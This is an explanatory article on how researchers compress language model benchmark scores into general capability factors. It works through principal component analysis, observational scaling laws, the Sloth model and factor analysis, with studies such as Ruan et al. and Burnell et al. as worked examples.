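# General Capability Factors Extracted from Language Model Benchmarks

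## Benchmark scores, correlation and the idea of a common factor

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score language models, usually by the share of tasks they solve. One benchmark may consist of school arithmetic, another of programming jobs or doctoral-level science questions. Models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, so statisticians can compress many scores into one number for general capability. Psychologists began doing this with human test scores in 1904, and AI researchers have borrowed much of their mathematics.

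Using a single good benchmark would be simpler, but most don't stay useful for long. A benchmark saturates when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, says this usually takes one to three years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that some benchmarks saturate within months.

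*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) estimates how common saturation is among 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, it divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R. The saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when noise could explain the whole gap and close to 0 when the top five models clearly differ. The index was 0.7 or higher on 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Saturation was only somewhat less common among newer benchmarks, affecting 42.9% of those less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old.

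The count of 29, or about half, is only a rough estimate of how many benchmarks are saturated in the strict sense. Before computing the standard error, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of test questions with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks don't dominate. If a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 88%, the index is about 0.8 with the square root, which counts as high saturation, but practically zero with the full 10,000. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions across their whole sample, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands, although their ranking hardly changed. The index can also be high when the top models cluster at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues define as stagnation.

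Even a new benchmark covers only part of the range from early to current models. The scores below come from Epoch AI's data for three mathematics benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (practice problems for an American high-school competition) and FrontierMath (problems up to research level). A dash marks a score missing from the data, and "high" is the setting at which a model reasons the most before answering.

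| Model | Release | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Feb 2023 | 11% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jun 2024 | – | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | Aug 2024 | – | 6% | 0% |
| o3-mini (high) | Jan 2025 | – | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Aug 2025 | – | 91% | 27% |

Two models released less than three weeks apart differed by 81 points on GSM8K, which then had almost no room left for higher scores. GPT-4 scored near the maximum on GSM8K but failed almost every competition problem. By August 2025, scores on the competition problems were also approaching the maximum. LLaMA-7B and GPT-5 have no test in common here, so they can be compared only through the models in between.

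### The score matrix and the positive manifold

A table like this one, with one row per model, one column per benchmark and a score in each filled cell, is a score matrix. In practice, most of the cells are empty. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which filled about 19% of the cells, even after they excluded every model with three scores or fewer. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses a smaller matrix of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, with 42% of the cells filled. The scores aren't missing at random, because developers stop running old benchmarks on new models, and the newest benchmarks didn't exist when the early models came out. As a result, the models furthest apart in capability tend to have the fewest benchmarks in common.

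To compare columns, we first standardize them by subtracting each column's mean from its scores and dividing the results by the column's standard deviation. Every benchmark then has mean 0 and variance 1, and a model's standardized score is the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the benchmark's mean. The correlation r between two benchmarks is the average product of their standardized scores. It is 1 when every model has the same standardized score on both, 0 when there is no linear relation between them, and negative when models that do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

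Four models in the table above have scores on both OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath, and the correlation between those scores is r = 0.91. Four models are too few to support a conclusion, and the correlation comes almost entirely from the gap between the two models from 2024 and the two from 2025. The correlation between GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME can't be computed because only GPT-4 has scores on both.

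A correlation matrix shows a positive manifold when all pairs of tests correlate positively across the models tested. Krakauer found a positive manifold among eight common benchmarks, counting only pairs with at least five models in common. All 28 correlations were above zero, ranging from 0.42 to 0.96 with a mean of 0.82. However, a positive correlation can be close to zero, as with the coding benchmark HumanEval and the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, which correlate at 0.04 elsewhere in the same paper.

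### Spearman's general factor, and what might lie behind it

The idea that one hidden variable could explain such a pattern comes from research on schoolchildren. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published *General Intelligence*, which reported the correlations among six measures for boys at a preparatory school: Classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent, and the ability to tell two close tones apart. All 15 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 for music with tone discrimination to 0.83 for Classics with French, with an average of 0.61.

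Spearman noticed that the correlations also had an order. Classics correlated most strongly with the other measures, French came next, and so on down to music, with hardly an exception. A single unobserved variable would produce that order. Suppose each test reflects a general factor plus something specific to the test, and call the strength of a test's tie to the factor its loading. The correlation between any two tests is then the product of their loadings. If we divide the correlation of Classics with another measure by the correlation of mathematics with that same measure, the ratio should therefore be the same whichever measure we choose. In Spearman's table the ratio is nearly constant for French (1.24), English (1.22) and music (1.24), but it is 1.47 for tone discrimination.

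Spearman's argument also relied on correcting for measurement error. An unreliable test correlates weakly with everything, even with another test of the same ability. Among 24 children at a village school, tests of hearing, sight and touch correlated with other people's judgments of the children's intelligence by only 0.38 on average. The sensory tests correlated with one another by 0.25, and the judgments with one another by 0.55. To correct for this unreliability, Spearman divided 0.38 by the square root of 0.25 × 0.55 and got roughly 1. He concluded that whatever the sensory tests had in common was the same thing that the judgments had in common, which was a bold conclusion given how few children there were and how large the corrections were.

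The data also contained an exception. Two Latin exercises correlated with each other more strongly than a general factor could explain, and so did two French exercises. Tests that closely resemble each other have something in common beyond the general factor, and the same complication can arise in a score matrix that includes several coding benchmarks.

Spearman accepted that the common element might be a group of functions, and left determining its nature as a "later and very different task". Psychologists have argued about it ever since. By 1916 Godfrey Thomson had proposed that overlap among many small abilities could make tests correlate without any general factor. Krakauer distinguishes *psychometric g*, the statistical regularity in how scores vary together, from *psychological g*, a single capacity that would cause that regularity. Evidence for psychometric g is easy to find, but it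 doesn't establish why the scores vary together.

In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2025) apply a strict standard for what counts as measurement. They follow the Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom, for whom a test validly measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. The height of mercury in a thermometer meets this standard, because physicists know how heat expands mercury. Nobody has a comparable account of why a language model scores 86% on a knowledge test. A reported reasoning ability of 2.3 for GPT-4 may be a position on a real underlying scale, or it may just summarize a pattern of answers with no single ability behind it. Truong and Koyejo point out that the data often cannot be used to tell which interpretation is correct.

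A summary of the scores is enough to rank models or estimate a missing score, so much practical work can be done without knowing why the scores correlate. The cause matters for predicting whether the pattern will hold for a new kind of model, or whether training that improves one skill should improve the rest.

### Three ways to get one number

Principal component analysis (PCA) weights the benchmarks so that the weighted sum of their standardized scores captures as much variance as possible. This sum is the first principal component, or PC1. The method makes no assumption about what produced the scores. Revelle (2012), in *Constructs, Components, and Factor Models*, calls PCA an observed-variable model because a component only recombines scores already in the table.

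Revelle describes factor analysis as a latent-variable model. It assumes that one or more unobserved variables account for what the tests share, with a remainder for each test. It estimates the loadings and each language model's score on each factor.

Item response theory models answers to individual questions. It assumes that the chance of a right answer rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases relative to the question's difficulty, and it estimates abilities and difficulties on the same scale. Ho and colleagues apply this idea to whole benchmarks, and their method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single capability scale.

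Missing scores affect the methods differently. An item response model can use each score individually, so missing scores do little harm as long as enough tests overlap. Basic principal component analysis needs a score on every benchmark for each model it includes. For a core set of five benchmarks, Krakauer could keep only 19 of the 39 models.

### Reading a variance share

Researchers who extract a component or factor usually report its variance share, the fraction of all variation in scores that it accounts for. A simple case makes clear how far such a number can be trusted. Suppose K tests all correlate with one another at the same positive r. Each standardized test has variance 1, so the total is K. No test deserves more weight than another, and PC1 is just the sum of the standardized scores, scaled so that the squared weights add up to 1. The plain sum has a variance of K from the tests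 themselves plus K(K − 1)r from the pairs. Scaling divides this by K and leaves 1 + (K − 1)r. As a fraction of the total variance, that is

variance share of PC1 = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

With r = 0.5 the share is 60% for five tests and 54% for twelve, and it sinks towards 50% as more tests come in. The tests hang together equally well in every case. With no correlation at all the formula still gives 20% for five tests and 8% for twelve. A reported share of 60% therefore means little until one knows how many tests went in, and it is a mistake to read 60% in one paper and 54% in another as a stronger and a weaker general factor. (In human test batteries, Krakauer notes, the first component typically takes 40–60%.)

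Real correlations are never all equal, so putting their average into the formula gives a lower bound on PC1's true share of the variance, usually a close one when the correlations are similar. For Spearman's six measures, whose correlations average 0.61, the formula gives about 68%. For eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, Krakauer reports a mean correlation of 0.90 across four benchmarks and a PC1 share of 92%, which is what the formula predicts. In cases like these, the variance share adds almost no information beyond the average correlation.

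A large first component also doesn't rule out an important second one. Suppose three coding tests and three law tests correlate at 0.8 within each subject and 0.5 across subjects. The average correlation is 0.62, and PC1 accounts for 68% of the variance, the same as for Spearman's boys. But the second component, which contrasts coding scores with law scores, accounts for another 18%. If all six tests had correlated at 0.62, the second component would have accounted for only 6%, but PC1's share would still have been 68%, so that share alone can't distinguish the two cases.

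A share of 60% also means that a model's score on a single test can differ considerably from what PC1 predicts. In the five-test example, each test correlates with PC1 at 0.77, which leaves 40% of the variation on each test unexplained. The share also depends on which models are included. Adding a few very weak and a few very strong models tends to raise the correlations, because the weak ones fail at everything. Krakauer warns that collections of language models spanning several years already have this spread, since the early models do badly on all the tests and the late ones do well.

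The first question is whether one factor dominates language models' scores after taking into account the number of tests, the choice of models and the size of the second component. Ho and colleagues build their scale on a single number for simplicity, while conceding that capability cannot really be reduced to one. The second question is whether an index built on such a factor could detect a jump, meaning a one-off rise in capability above the earlier trend line. A model that leaps ahead may do so on tests that are already saturated, or on tests so hard that its rivals all score near zero, and it will often have only a few scores when people first want to know whether a jump has occurred.

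## Principal components and observational scaling laws

Principal component analysis is the simplest of the three methods, but several of its steps involve a choice that can change the result.

### From a score matrix to components

Principal component analysis needs a complete matrix, so the analyst must first fill any gaps. One common procedure puts the benchmark's mean score in each empty cell, finds the first component, replaces the filled-in values with that component's predictions, and repeats until the values stop changing. This does little harm if only a few cells are empty. If most are empty, it builds a one-factor pattern into the data before the analyst measures how strong that pattern is.

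Next, the analyst either standardizes the scores or only centres them, subtracting each benchmark's mean without dividing by the standard deviation. Call the resulting table Z, with one row for each of the n models. The matrix

R = ZᵀZ / n

holds the average product of the centred scores for every pair of benchmarks (Zᵀ is Z with rows and columns swapped). With standardized scores R is the correlation matrix, and without that division it is the covariance matrix.

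For a set of weights v, one per benchmark, the weighted sum of scores has variance vᵀRv, and PC1 is the sum that makes this as large as possible. Bigger weights would always increase it, so the method requires the squared weights to add up to 1. Maximizing the variance under that condition leads to

R v = λ v

A vector v that solves this equation is an eigenvector of R, meaning that multiplying it by R changes its length but not its direction. The number λ is its eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the weighted sum. The eigenvector with the largest λ gives PC1, the next largest gives PC2, and so on. A component's variance share is its λ divided by the sum of all the λs. To place a model on a component, we multiply its centred scores by the weights and add them up:

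s = v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + v₃z₃ + …

If scores on two tests are standardized and correlate at 0.8, PC1 weights the tests equally and has λ = 1.8, while PC2 is the difference between them and has λ = 0.2, so the components explain 90% and 10% of the variance. If the analyst instead centres the scores without standardizing them, and the tests have standard deviations of 20 and 5 percentage points, PC1's share rises to 98%, with weights of 0.98 and 0.20. PC1 then mostly follows the test with the wider spread, even though the correlation is still 0.8.

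### Seventy-seven models on eight benchmarks

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from the resources that went into it, usually its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training). Researchers normally fit one by training the same kind of model at many sizes, which few can afford. Published model families often come in only three to five sizes, too few to fit a reliable curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) pools existing models instead of training new ones.

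They collected 77 base models from 21 families, including Llama, Qwen, Pythia and the code-trained StarCoder. (A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions.) Less than 1% of the scores on the eight benchmarks were missing. These are the weights of the first three components:

| Benchmark | What it tests | PC1 | PC2 | PC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
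| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
| HellaSwag | Commonsense sentence completion | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| ARC-C | Grade-school science | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Winogrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| XWinograd | The same in several languages | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |

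PC1 accounts for nearly 80% of the variance and the first three components for about 97%. Ruan and colleagues interpret PC1 as general capability, PC2 as reasoning and PC3 as programming. They centred the scores but didn't standardize them, because most of the benchmarks already run from 0 to 1. Their 80% is therefore a share of the variance in raw scores and isn't comparable with shares computed from correlations. Benchmarks whose scores vary more also get more weight.

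PC2 can distinguish models that are similar on PC1. The trend lines for their families put BLOOM and Qwen1.5-1.8B close to the average on PC1, but the two models are far apart on PC2. BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, took about 15 times as much compute to train as Qwen1.5-1.8B. BLOOM scores higher on HellaSwag (76% against 61%), but the smaller Qwen model scores higher on MMLU (47% against 31%) and HumanEval (18% against 12%).

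It's less clear that PC2 measures a separate ability, because a single capability could also produce a second component. If scores on an easy test rose early and then levelled off, while scores on a hard test stayed near zero and rose later, the two plotted against each other would follow a bent path. One component can only describe a straight line, so the analysis would need a second to capture the bend. The data partly fit this account. Pythia models move towards the commonsense end of PC2 as they grow, while the much stronger Llama-2 models move towards the maths and programming end. BLOOM and Qwen1.5-1.8B are harder to explain this way, because each is clearly better than the other at something.

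### Same capabilities, different efficiency

Within a family, Ruan and colleagues found that a model's position S on a component rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute C:

S ≈ θ log C + ν

The slope θ and the intercept ν differ from family to family. For PC1, the line explained more than 90% of the variance (R² > 0.9) in each family shown. This is weak evidence of a linear relationship for Llama-2, which has only three models, since almost any three steadily rising points lie close to a line. The evidence is much stronger for Pythia and OPT, which have eight models each and R² values of 0.99 and 0.98. The fit is less consistent for PC2, where R² is 0.99 for Pythia but close to zero for Falcon and Qwen1.5.

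Model families differ in compute efficiency because developers use different data and training recipes, so the same number of operations produces different amounts of capability. Ruan and colleagues assume that those differences affect harder tasks only through the components. If two models from different families have the same component scores, they should do equally well on a new task, however much compute each took to train. This assumption lets them pool 21 families on one curve and include models such as GPT-4, whose training compute OpenAI hasn't published.

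The slopes are an imperfect measure of efficiency. Ten times the compute raises PC1 by 0.52 in the Llama-2 family but by only 0.13 in the older OPT family. The OPT models score between 25% and 27% on MMLU at nearly every size, about what guessing would score on four-option questions. Any progress they make in general knowledge doesn't show up in those scores, so part of the gap in slopes comes from the choice of tests.

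Phi, a family of small models trained largely on synthetic text, gets unusually high PC1 scores for its compute, but the compute figure leaves out the compute used to generate that text.

### Predicting harder tasks

To predict a score Y between 0 and 1 on a harder task, Ruan and colleagues pass a weighted sum of the components through an S-shaped curve:

Y ≈ σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

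Another parameter allows for a minimum score above zero, but it made little difference in most fits. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that earlier benchmark scaling laws have the same logistic form, with scale in place of the capability scores.

The weighted sum has no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues convert it into the compute that a Llama-2 model would need to reach the same value. For a word-unscrambling task, the formula becomes σ(2.00 log₁₀ C − 6.11), with C in units of 10²¹ operations. Llama-2 7B took 84 of these units to train and Llama-2 70B took 840, so the formula gives them scores of 9% and 43%.

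They first tried this on "emergent" abilities, where small models score near chance and larger ones suddenly do well. They fitted the curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. For arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff to a quarter of that compute and dropped GSM8K from the matrix, because too many of the weaker models could already do the arithmetic.

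A second set of tests used instruction-tuned models on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a model to act over many steps. The held-out models were the top 10%, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The third set covered prompting methods on GSM8K. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Self-consistency repeats this several times (five in these tests) and takes the most common answer.

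The table gives the root mean squared error on held-out models, in percentage points. A dash means the comparison wasn't possible because the developers hadn't published the compute.

| Task | Training compute | PC1 only | Three components | Four components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| Persian question answering | 10 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 27 | 60 | 13 | 22 |
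| 2-digit multiplication | 33 | 25 | 11 | 18 |
| AgentBench | – | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| AgentBoard | – | 14 | 6 | 13 |
| GSM8K, plain prompting | 6 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19 | 14 | 7 | 17 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 19 | 15 | 7 | 16 |

Three principal components predicted performance better than training compute on all seven tasks where both were available. PC1 alone accounts for nearly 80% of the variance in the original benchmarks, but it predicted some new tasks poorly. It was worse than compute on word unscrambling, and its prediction for subtraction was off by 60 points.

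The errors in the three-component column are probably somewhat too low. Ruan and colleagues chose three components partly because that number worked best across most of these experiments, so the held-out models had some influence on the method. The agent results also depend on very few models, since the top 10% of the 27 instruction-tuned models is at most three.

The emergence results show how a sudden rise on one benchmark can come from a steady rise in capability. On the fitted curve for 3-digit subtraction, going from 10% to 90% correct takes about six times the Llama-2-equivalent compute, whereas the same gain on word unscrambling takes about 160 times. Neighbouring models in a family can easily differ several-fold in compute, so one may fail at subtraction while the next succeeds, with no model scoring in between.

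The prompting results are similar. The curves predict that chain of thought raises the GSM8K score from 6% to 17% for a model equivalent to Llama-2 7B, and from 17% to 61% for one equivalent to Llama-2 70B. Chain of thought helps stronger models far more, and data from the weaker models was enough to predict this fairly well.

The fitted weights are weak evidence of which abilities a task requires, because when benchmarks correlate this strongly, many different sets of weights fit the data about equally well. When the weights are translated back into benchmarks, HumanEval has the largest weight for both agent collections, and Ruan and colleagues conclude that programming ability is important for agents. That seems plausible, but the same procedure gives subtraction a weight of 34 on XWinograd, a multilingual pronoun test, and 20 on HumanEval, although subtraction clearly doesn't depend mainly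 on resolving pronouns.

### Where the extrapolation failed

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and later tested them, without refitting, on 20 models released by the start of September, including Llama 3.1 405B. This is better evidence than the original held-out tests because nobody could have tuned the method to models that didn't exist yet. On the four emergent tasks, they reported test errors of 6 to 11 points, compared with 11 to 35 points for forecasts from training compute. Forecasts for plain prompting on GSM8K were less accurate than before but still more accurate than those from compute. Ruan and colleagues also fitted new curves for three harder benchmarks and predicted larger models' scores to within 3 to 5 points, although even the best scores on two of these benchmarks were low.

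Other checks went less well:

- On a task of transcribing words into phonetic symbols, the typical error was 31 points. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks may not cover the skill. Compute did even worse, at 65 points.
- On 3-digit subtraction with the normal cutoff, compute was more accurate, with an error of 5 points against 18 for the components.
- Compute also won on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with chain-of-thought prompting (6 points against 10). Averaging over many tasks may have smoothed out the differences between families.
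- When they varied the cutoff between weak and strong models, the components had about twice the overall error of compute on Persian question answering.
- When they held out the top 20% of models on AgentBench, the predictions were too low, by about 8 points.

The approach also assumes that benchmark questions haven't leaked into the training data and that all the models in a family are equally efficient. A leak would raise a model's component scores without a matching gain on new tasks.

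### Sloth and shared slopes

The method has a practical limitation. It predicts how an existing model will do on a new task, but it needs that model's benchmark scores first. Predicting a model that nobody has trained yet means extending the family's own compute line, and a family with one or two models doesn't have a usable line. Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, addressed this by assuming that all families improve at the same rate and differ only in their starting level. One small model is then enough to place a new family. Their formula for a skill is

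skill = α + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s)(log t)

where s is the number of parameters and t the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. Only α, the efficiency term, depends on the family. Keeping s and t apart also drops the assumption that total compute, roughly 6st, is all that matters. Each benchmark score is then an S-shaped function of a weighted sum of the skills, with an allowance for lucky guesses. The weights serve as factor loadings, and the program estimates them together with everything else instead of extracting components first.

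Shared slopes seem to conflict with the very different slopes that Ruan and colleagues found. The S-shaped curve may explain the difference, because a weak model family can gain skill at the normal rate while its scores stay near chance. Measured with a linear component, that family would have a shallow slope.

Maia Polo and colleagues tested Sloth on 12 benchmarks and 30 model families. For one family at a time, they left out the larger models and predicted their scores from the smallest. Sloth's errors were often lower than those of the alternatives, including one that predicts principal components from compute. Its errors were also similar to or lower than those of a variant with a separate skill for each benchmark, so using only a few skills to model all 12 benchmarks reduced accuracy little or not at all.

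The version with three skills predicted best on the benchmarks combined, and Maia Polo and colleagues named the skills reasoning, knowledge and instruction following. Reasoning depended mainly on model size, and knowledge on both size and the amount of data. Instruction tuning greatly improved instruction following but had mixed effects on the other two. The names are less certain than the predictions because, as in any exploratory factor model, one can rotate the skills into different combinations without changing the predicted scores. Instruction following blends into the other skills in the two-skill version, and it also loses its clear interpretation in the four-skill version.

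Sloth can also predict how much a model gains from repeated attempts at a problem. If the model solves a question with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a 5% chance per try becomes 99% after 100 tries. Maia Polo and colleagues estimated p for each question in a mathematics benchmark from the skills of seven models, then accurately predicted the gains of three larger ones. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) also uses item response models to fit the effects of both training compute and repeated attempts. The older laws it builds on need separate parameters for each pairing of model and benchmark.

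### Checking safety benchmarks against PC1

*Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) checks what safety benchmarks measure by correlating models' results on them with a single capabilities score, the first principal component of the same models' results on capability benchmarks. The title refers to presenting ordinary capability gains as progress in safety.

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked the capabilities score or training compute. Correlations were high for benchmarks of alignment, truthfulness, scalable oversight (supervising models on tasks that are hard for people to check) and resistance to fixed sets of adversarial inputs. They were fairly low for bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to attacks that adapt to the model. Measures of sycophancy and weaponization risk correlated negatively with capability.

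If a safety benchmark correlates highly with general capability, a higher score is poor evidence that a new safety technique works unless the models compared are equally capable. The benchmark can still be useful, since more capable models may really be more truthful.

The correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. TruthfulQA has a weight of only 0.08 on PC1 in the 2024 matrix of base models, which seems at odds with the strong link between truthfulness and capability in *Safetywashing*. One reason for the low weight is that TruthfulQA scores have a narrow spread and the matrix wasn't standardized. Another is that scores fall from 48% to 33% between the smallest and largest Pythia models but rise from 38% to 60% across the newer Qwen1.5 family. A sample of mostly recent models would therefore show a much stronger correlation than one with many early models.

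### Reasoning models

The 2024 experiments predate reasoning models, and Ruan and colleagues left heavier use of computation at answer time to future work. Their compute figure covers only pretraining, the initial stage of learning from text. It omits reinforcement learning after pretraining and the computation spent on each answer, both of which *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes. Two reasoning models with the same pretraining compute can differ greatly in both, so there is no obvious reason to expect the linear relationship between log compute and PC1 to hold for such models.

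Extending the line would be risky even if it accounted for reinforcement learning. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a straight line and an S-shaped curve both fit the scores well over the observed range of training but diverged beyond it. The better predictor varied by training run and benchmark. The average of five benchmarks followed a smoother trend than some of the individual benchmarks did, so a good fit to an average doesn't guarantee good predictions for each benchmark. These studies examined compute and did not test principal components.

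Predicting performance on harder tasks from the components doesn't use training compute as an input, so it could still work for reasoning models, although probably not with the old weights. When Ruan and colleagues switched from plain prompting to chain of thought on GSM8K, the weight on HumanEval rose from 2.3 to 3.6 and the weight on MMLU from 2.1 to 2.9. The benchmarks would also need replacing, because GPT-4 already scored 96% on ARC-C and 95% on HellaSwag in 2023. PC1 is a weighted sum of scores that can't exceed 100%, so it has a maximum too, and it can't register any further gains in capability once a model reaches that maximum.

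## Factor analysis of language model scores

An awkward answer format or a batch of mislabelled questions can distort a benchmark score. Factor analysis models such distortions with a separate term. Principal component analysis has no such term, so some of the distortion ends up in PC1 along with capability.

### Shared and test-specific variance

For each language model, the method assumes

z = Lf + e

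where z is the list of the model's standardized scores, f its position on one or more factors, L the table of loadings, and e a list of test-specific remainders. The remainders must be uncorrelated with the factors and with each other. If the factors are also uncorrelated, the correlation matrix is

R = LLᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ has the variances of the remainders on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The remainders therefore add to each test's own variance, but only the loadings can make two tests correlate. With one factor, the correlation is the product of the two loadings, as in Spearman's argument. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that principal component analysis, read as a model of common factors, amounts to setting e to zero. The analogy with human testing is mathematical rather than cognitive, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) puts it: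 tasks take the place of test questions, and language models take the place of the people answering them.

In the earlier example of five tests that all correlate at 0.5, PC1 accounts for 60% of the total variance. A single factor with a loading of 0.71 on every test reproduces the correlations exactly but accounts for 50% of the total variance, because the other half of each test's variance is specific to that test. This factor accounts for 100% of the variance that the tests share. To interpret a reported percentage, a reader therefore needs to know whether it describes a principal component or a factor, and whether it is a share of the total variance or of the shared variance.

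Holm, Hansen and Nielsen (2024), in *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models*, tested 83 models on eight Danish-language tasks, including questions from the Danish citizenship test, and found that one principal component explained 75% of the variance. They also ran a factor analysis of the same scores, and the paper puts the first factor's share of the variance at 93% in one place and 95% in another. The first two factors had eigenvalues of 5.9 and 0.3, and they calculated the first factor's share by dividing 5.9 by the sum of the factors' eigenvalues. Dividing by 8, the total variance of eight standardized tests, gives 74%.

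### Rotation and bifactor models

In exploratory factor analysis, every test can load on every factor, and the analyst interprets the resulting pattern. In confirmatory factor analysis, the analyst decides beforehand which tests belong to which factor, fixes the other loadings at zero, and checks whether this model can reproduce the correlations.

With two or more factors, an exploratory analysis has no unique solution. Take the earlier example of three coding tests and three law tests that correlate at 0.8 within a subject and 0.5 across subjects. Each of these descriptions reproduces the correlations exactly:

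| Description | Loadings | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|
| One factor for all tests, one contrasting coding with law | 0.81 on the first; 0.39 (coding) or −0.39 (law) on the second | 65% and 15% |
| Two factors that correlate at 0.63 | 0.89 on the test's own subject, 0 on the other | 40% and 40% |
| A general factor and two subject factors, all uncorrelated | 0.71 on the general factor, 0.55 on the test's own subject | 50%, 15% and 15% |

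A rotation converts the first description into the second. The analyst turns the axes so that each test loads mainly on one factor, which makes the factors easier to name. Varimax rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, while oblimin rotation lets them correlate. A rotation can remove a general factor from the table of loadings, but if the new factors are allowed to correlate, the general factor still shows up in their correlations.

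The third description is a bifactor model, in which every test loads on a general factor and some tests also load on a narrower group factor. Analysts often report omega hierarchical (ω_h) with it. This is the proportion of variance in the total score, summed over all tests, that comes from the general factor:

ω_h = (sum of the general loadings)² / variance of the total score

In the example, ω_h is 18/24.6 = 0.73. This is higher than the general factor's 50% share because the subject-specific and test-specific parts partly cancel out when we add up the test scores.

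### How many factors, and how good a fit

The oldest rule for choosing the number of factors, the Kaiser criterion, is to keep those with eigenvalues above 1, which account for more variance than a single test contributes. In small samples, this rule keeps too many factors because noise alone can produce eigenvalues well above 1. If 29 models had purely random scores on 27 tests, the largest eigenvalue would typically be about 3.5.

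Parallel analysis corrects for this. The analyst simulates many tables of random scores with the same number of rows and columns, and keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding simulated ones. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), for example, uses 500 simulated tables and requires each retained factor's eigenvalue to exceed the 95th percentile of the corresponding simulated values.

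The Kaiser criterion can also miss real factors. Krakauer uses it to support a single factor in the core set of five benchmarks, where PC1 accounts for 90% of the variance. The five eigenvalues add up to 5 and the first is about 4.5, so the other four share 0.5. None of them could reach the criterion's threshold of 1, even if one reflected a real factor.

Once the analyst has chosen a factor model, fit indices measure how closely it reproduces the observed correlations:

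- The comparative fit index (CFI) compares it with a baseline in which no tests correlate. A value of 1 is best, and 0 means no improvement on the baseline.
- The Tucker–Lewis index (TLI) is similar but penalizes extra parameters.
- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and 0 is best.
- The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between an observed correlation and the predicted one.

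By common conventions, a CFI or TLI of at least 0.95 indicates good fit, and 0.90 is tolerable. Usual upper limits for RMSEA and SRMR range from 0.06 to 0.10.

### Three factors in 29 early models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) carried out the first factor analysis of language models in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the scores of 29 models, including GPT-3, InstructGPT and BLOOM, on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad test suite from Stanford. The correlations between tasks were mostly positive, with a mean of 0.56. Using the Hull method, which weighs better fit against extra complexity, they chose three factors. Together these explained 82% of the variance, and no single factor explained more than 33%.

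After an oblimin rotation, the factors were named comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Summarizing BBC articles loaded on comprehension at 0.91, and GSM8K loaded on reasoning at 0.96. The language modelling factor came from tasks that measure how well a model predicts the next token in samples of English. Some tests didn't fit the names well. BBQ, a test of social bias, loaded on reasoning at 1.01 (loadings can exceed 1 when factors correlate), while two tests of deductive reasoning loaded on it at only 0.40 and 0.28.

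Comprehension correlated with reasoning at 0.51 and with language modelling at 0.43. The correlation between reasoning and language modelling was only 0.22, and its confidence interval included zero. Instruction tuning seems to partly explain this weak correlation. Tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (r = 0.44) but lower on language modelling (r = −0.50), which makes sense because tuning moves a model away from pure next-token prediction.

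The evidence for exactly three factors is weak. The fit was poor (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), as Burnell and colleagues expected when estimating more than 100 quantities from 29 models. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, also found three factors with nearly the same tests in each. But it used the same 29 models, so it couldn't show whether the result would hold for other models.

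The reasoning factor also depends heavily on the two largest InstructGPT models, which are closely related. They scored 3.6 and 3.1 on it, the next model scored 1.0, and the other 26 were all between −0.6 and 0.6, so the two account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores. Any tests that these two models could do and the others mostly couldn't would have ended up on the same factor, whether or not the tests required the same ability.

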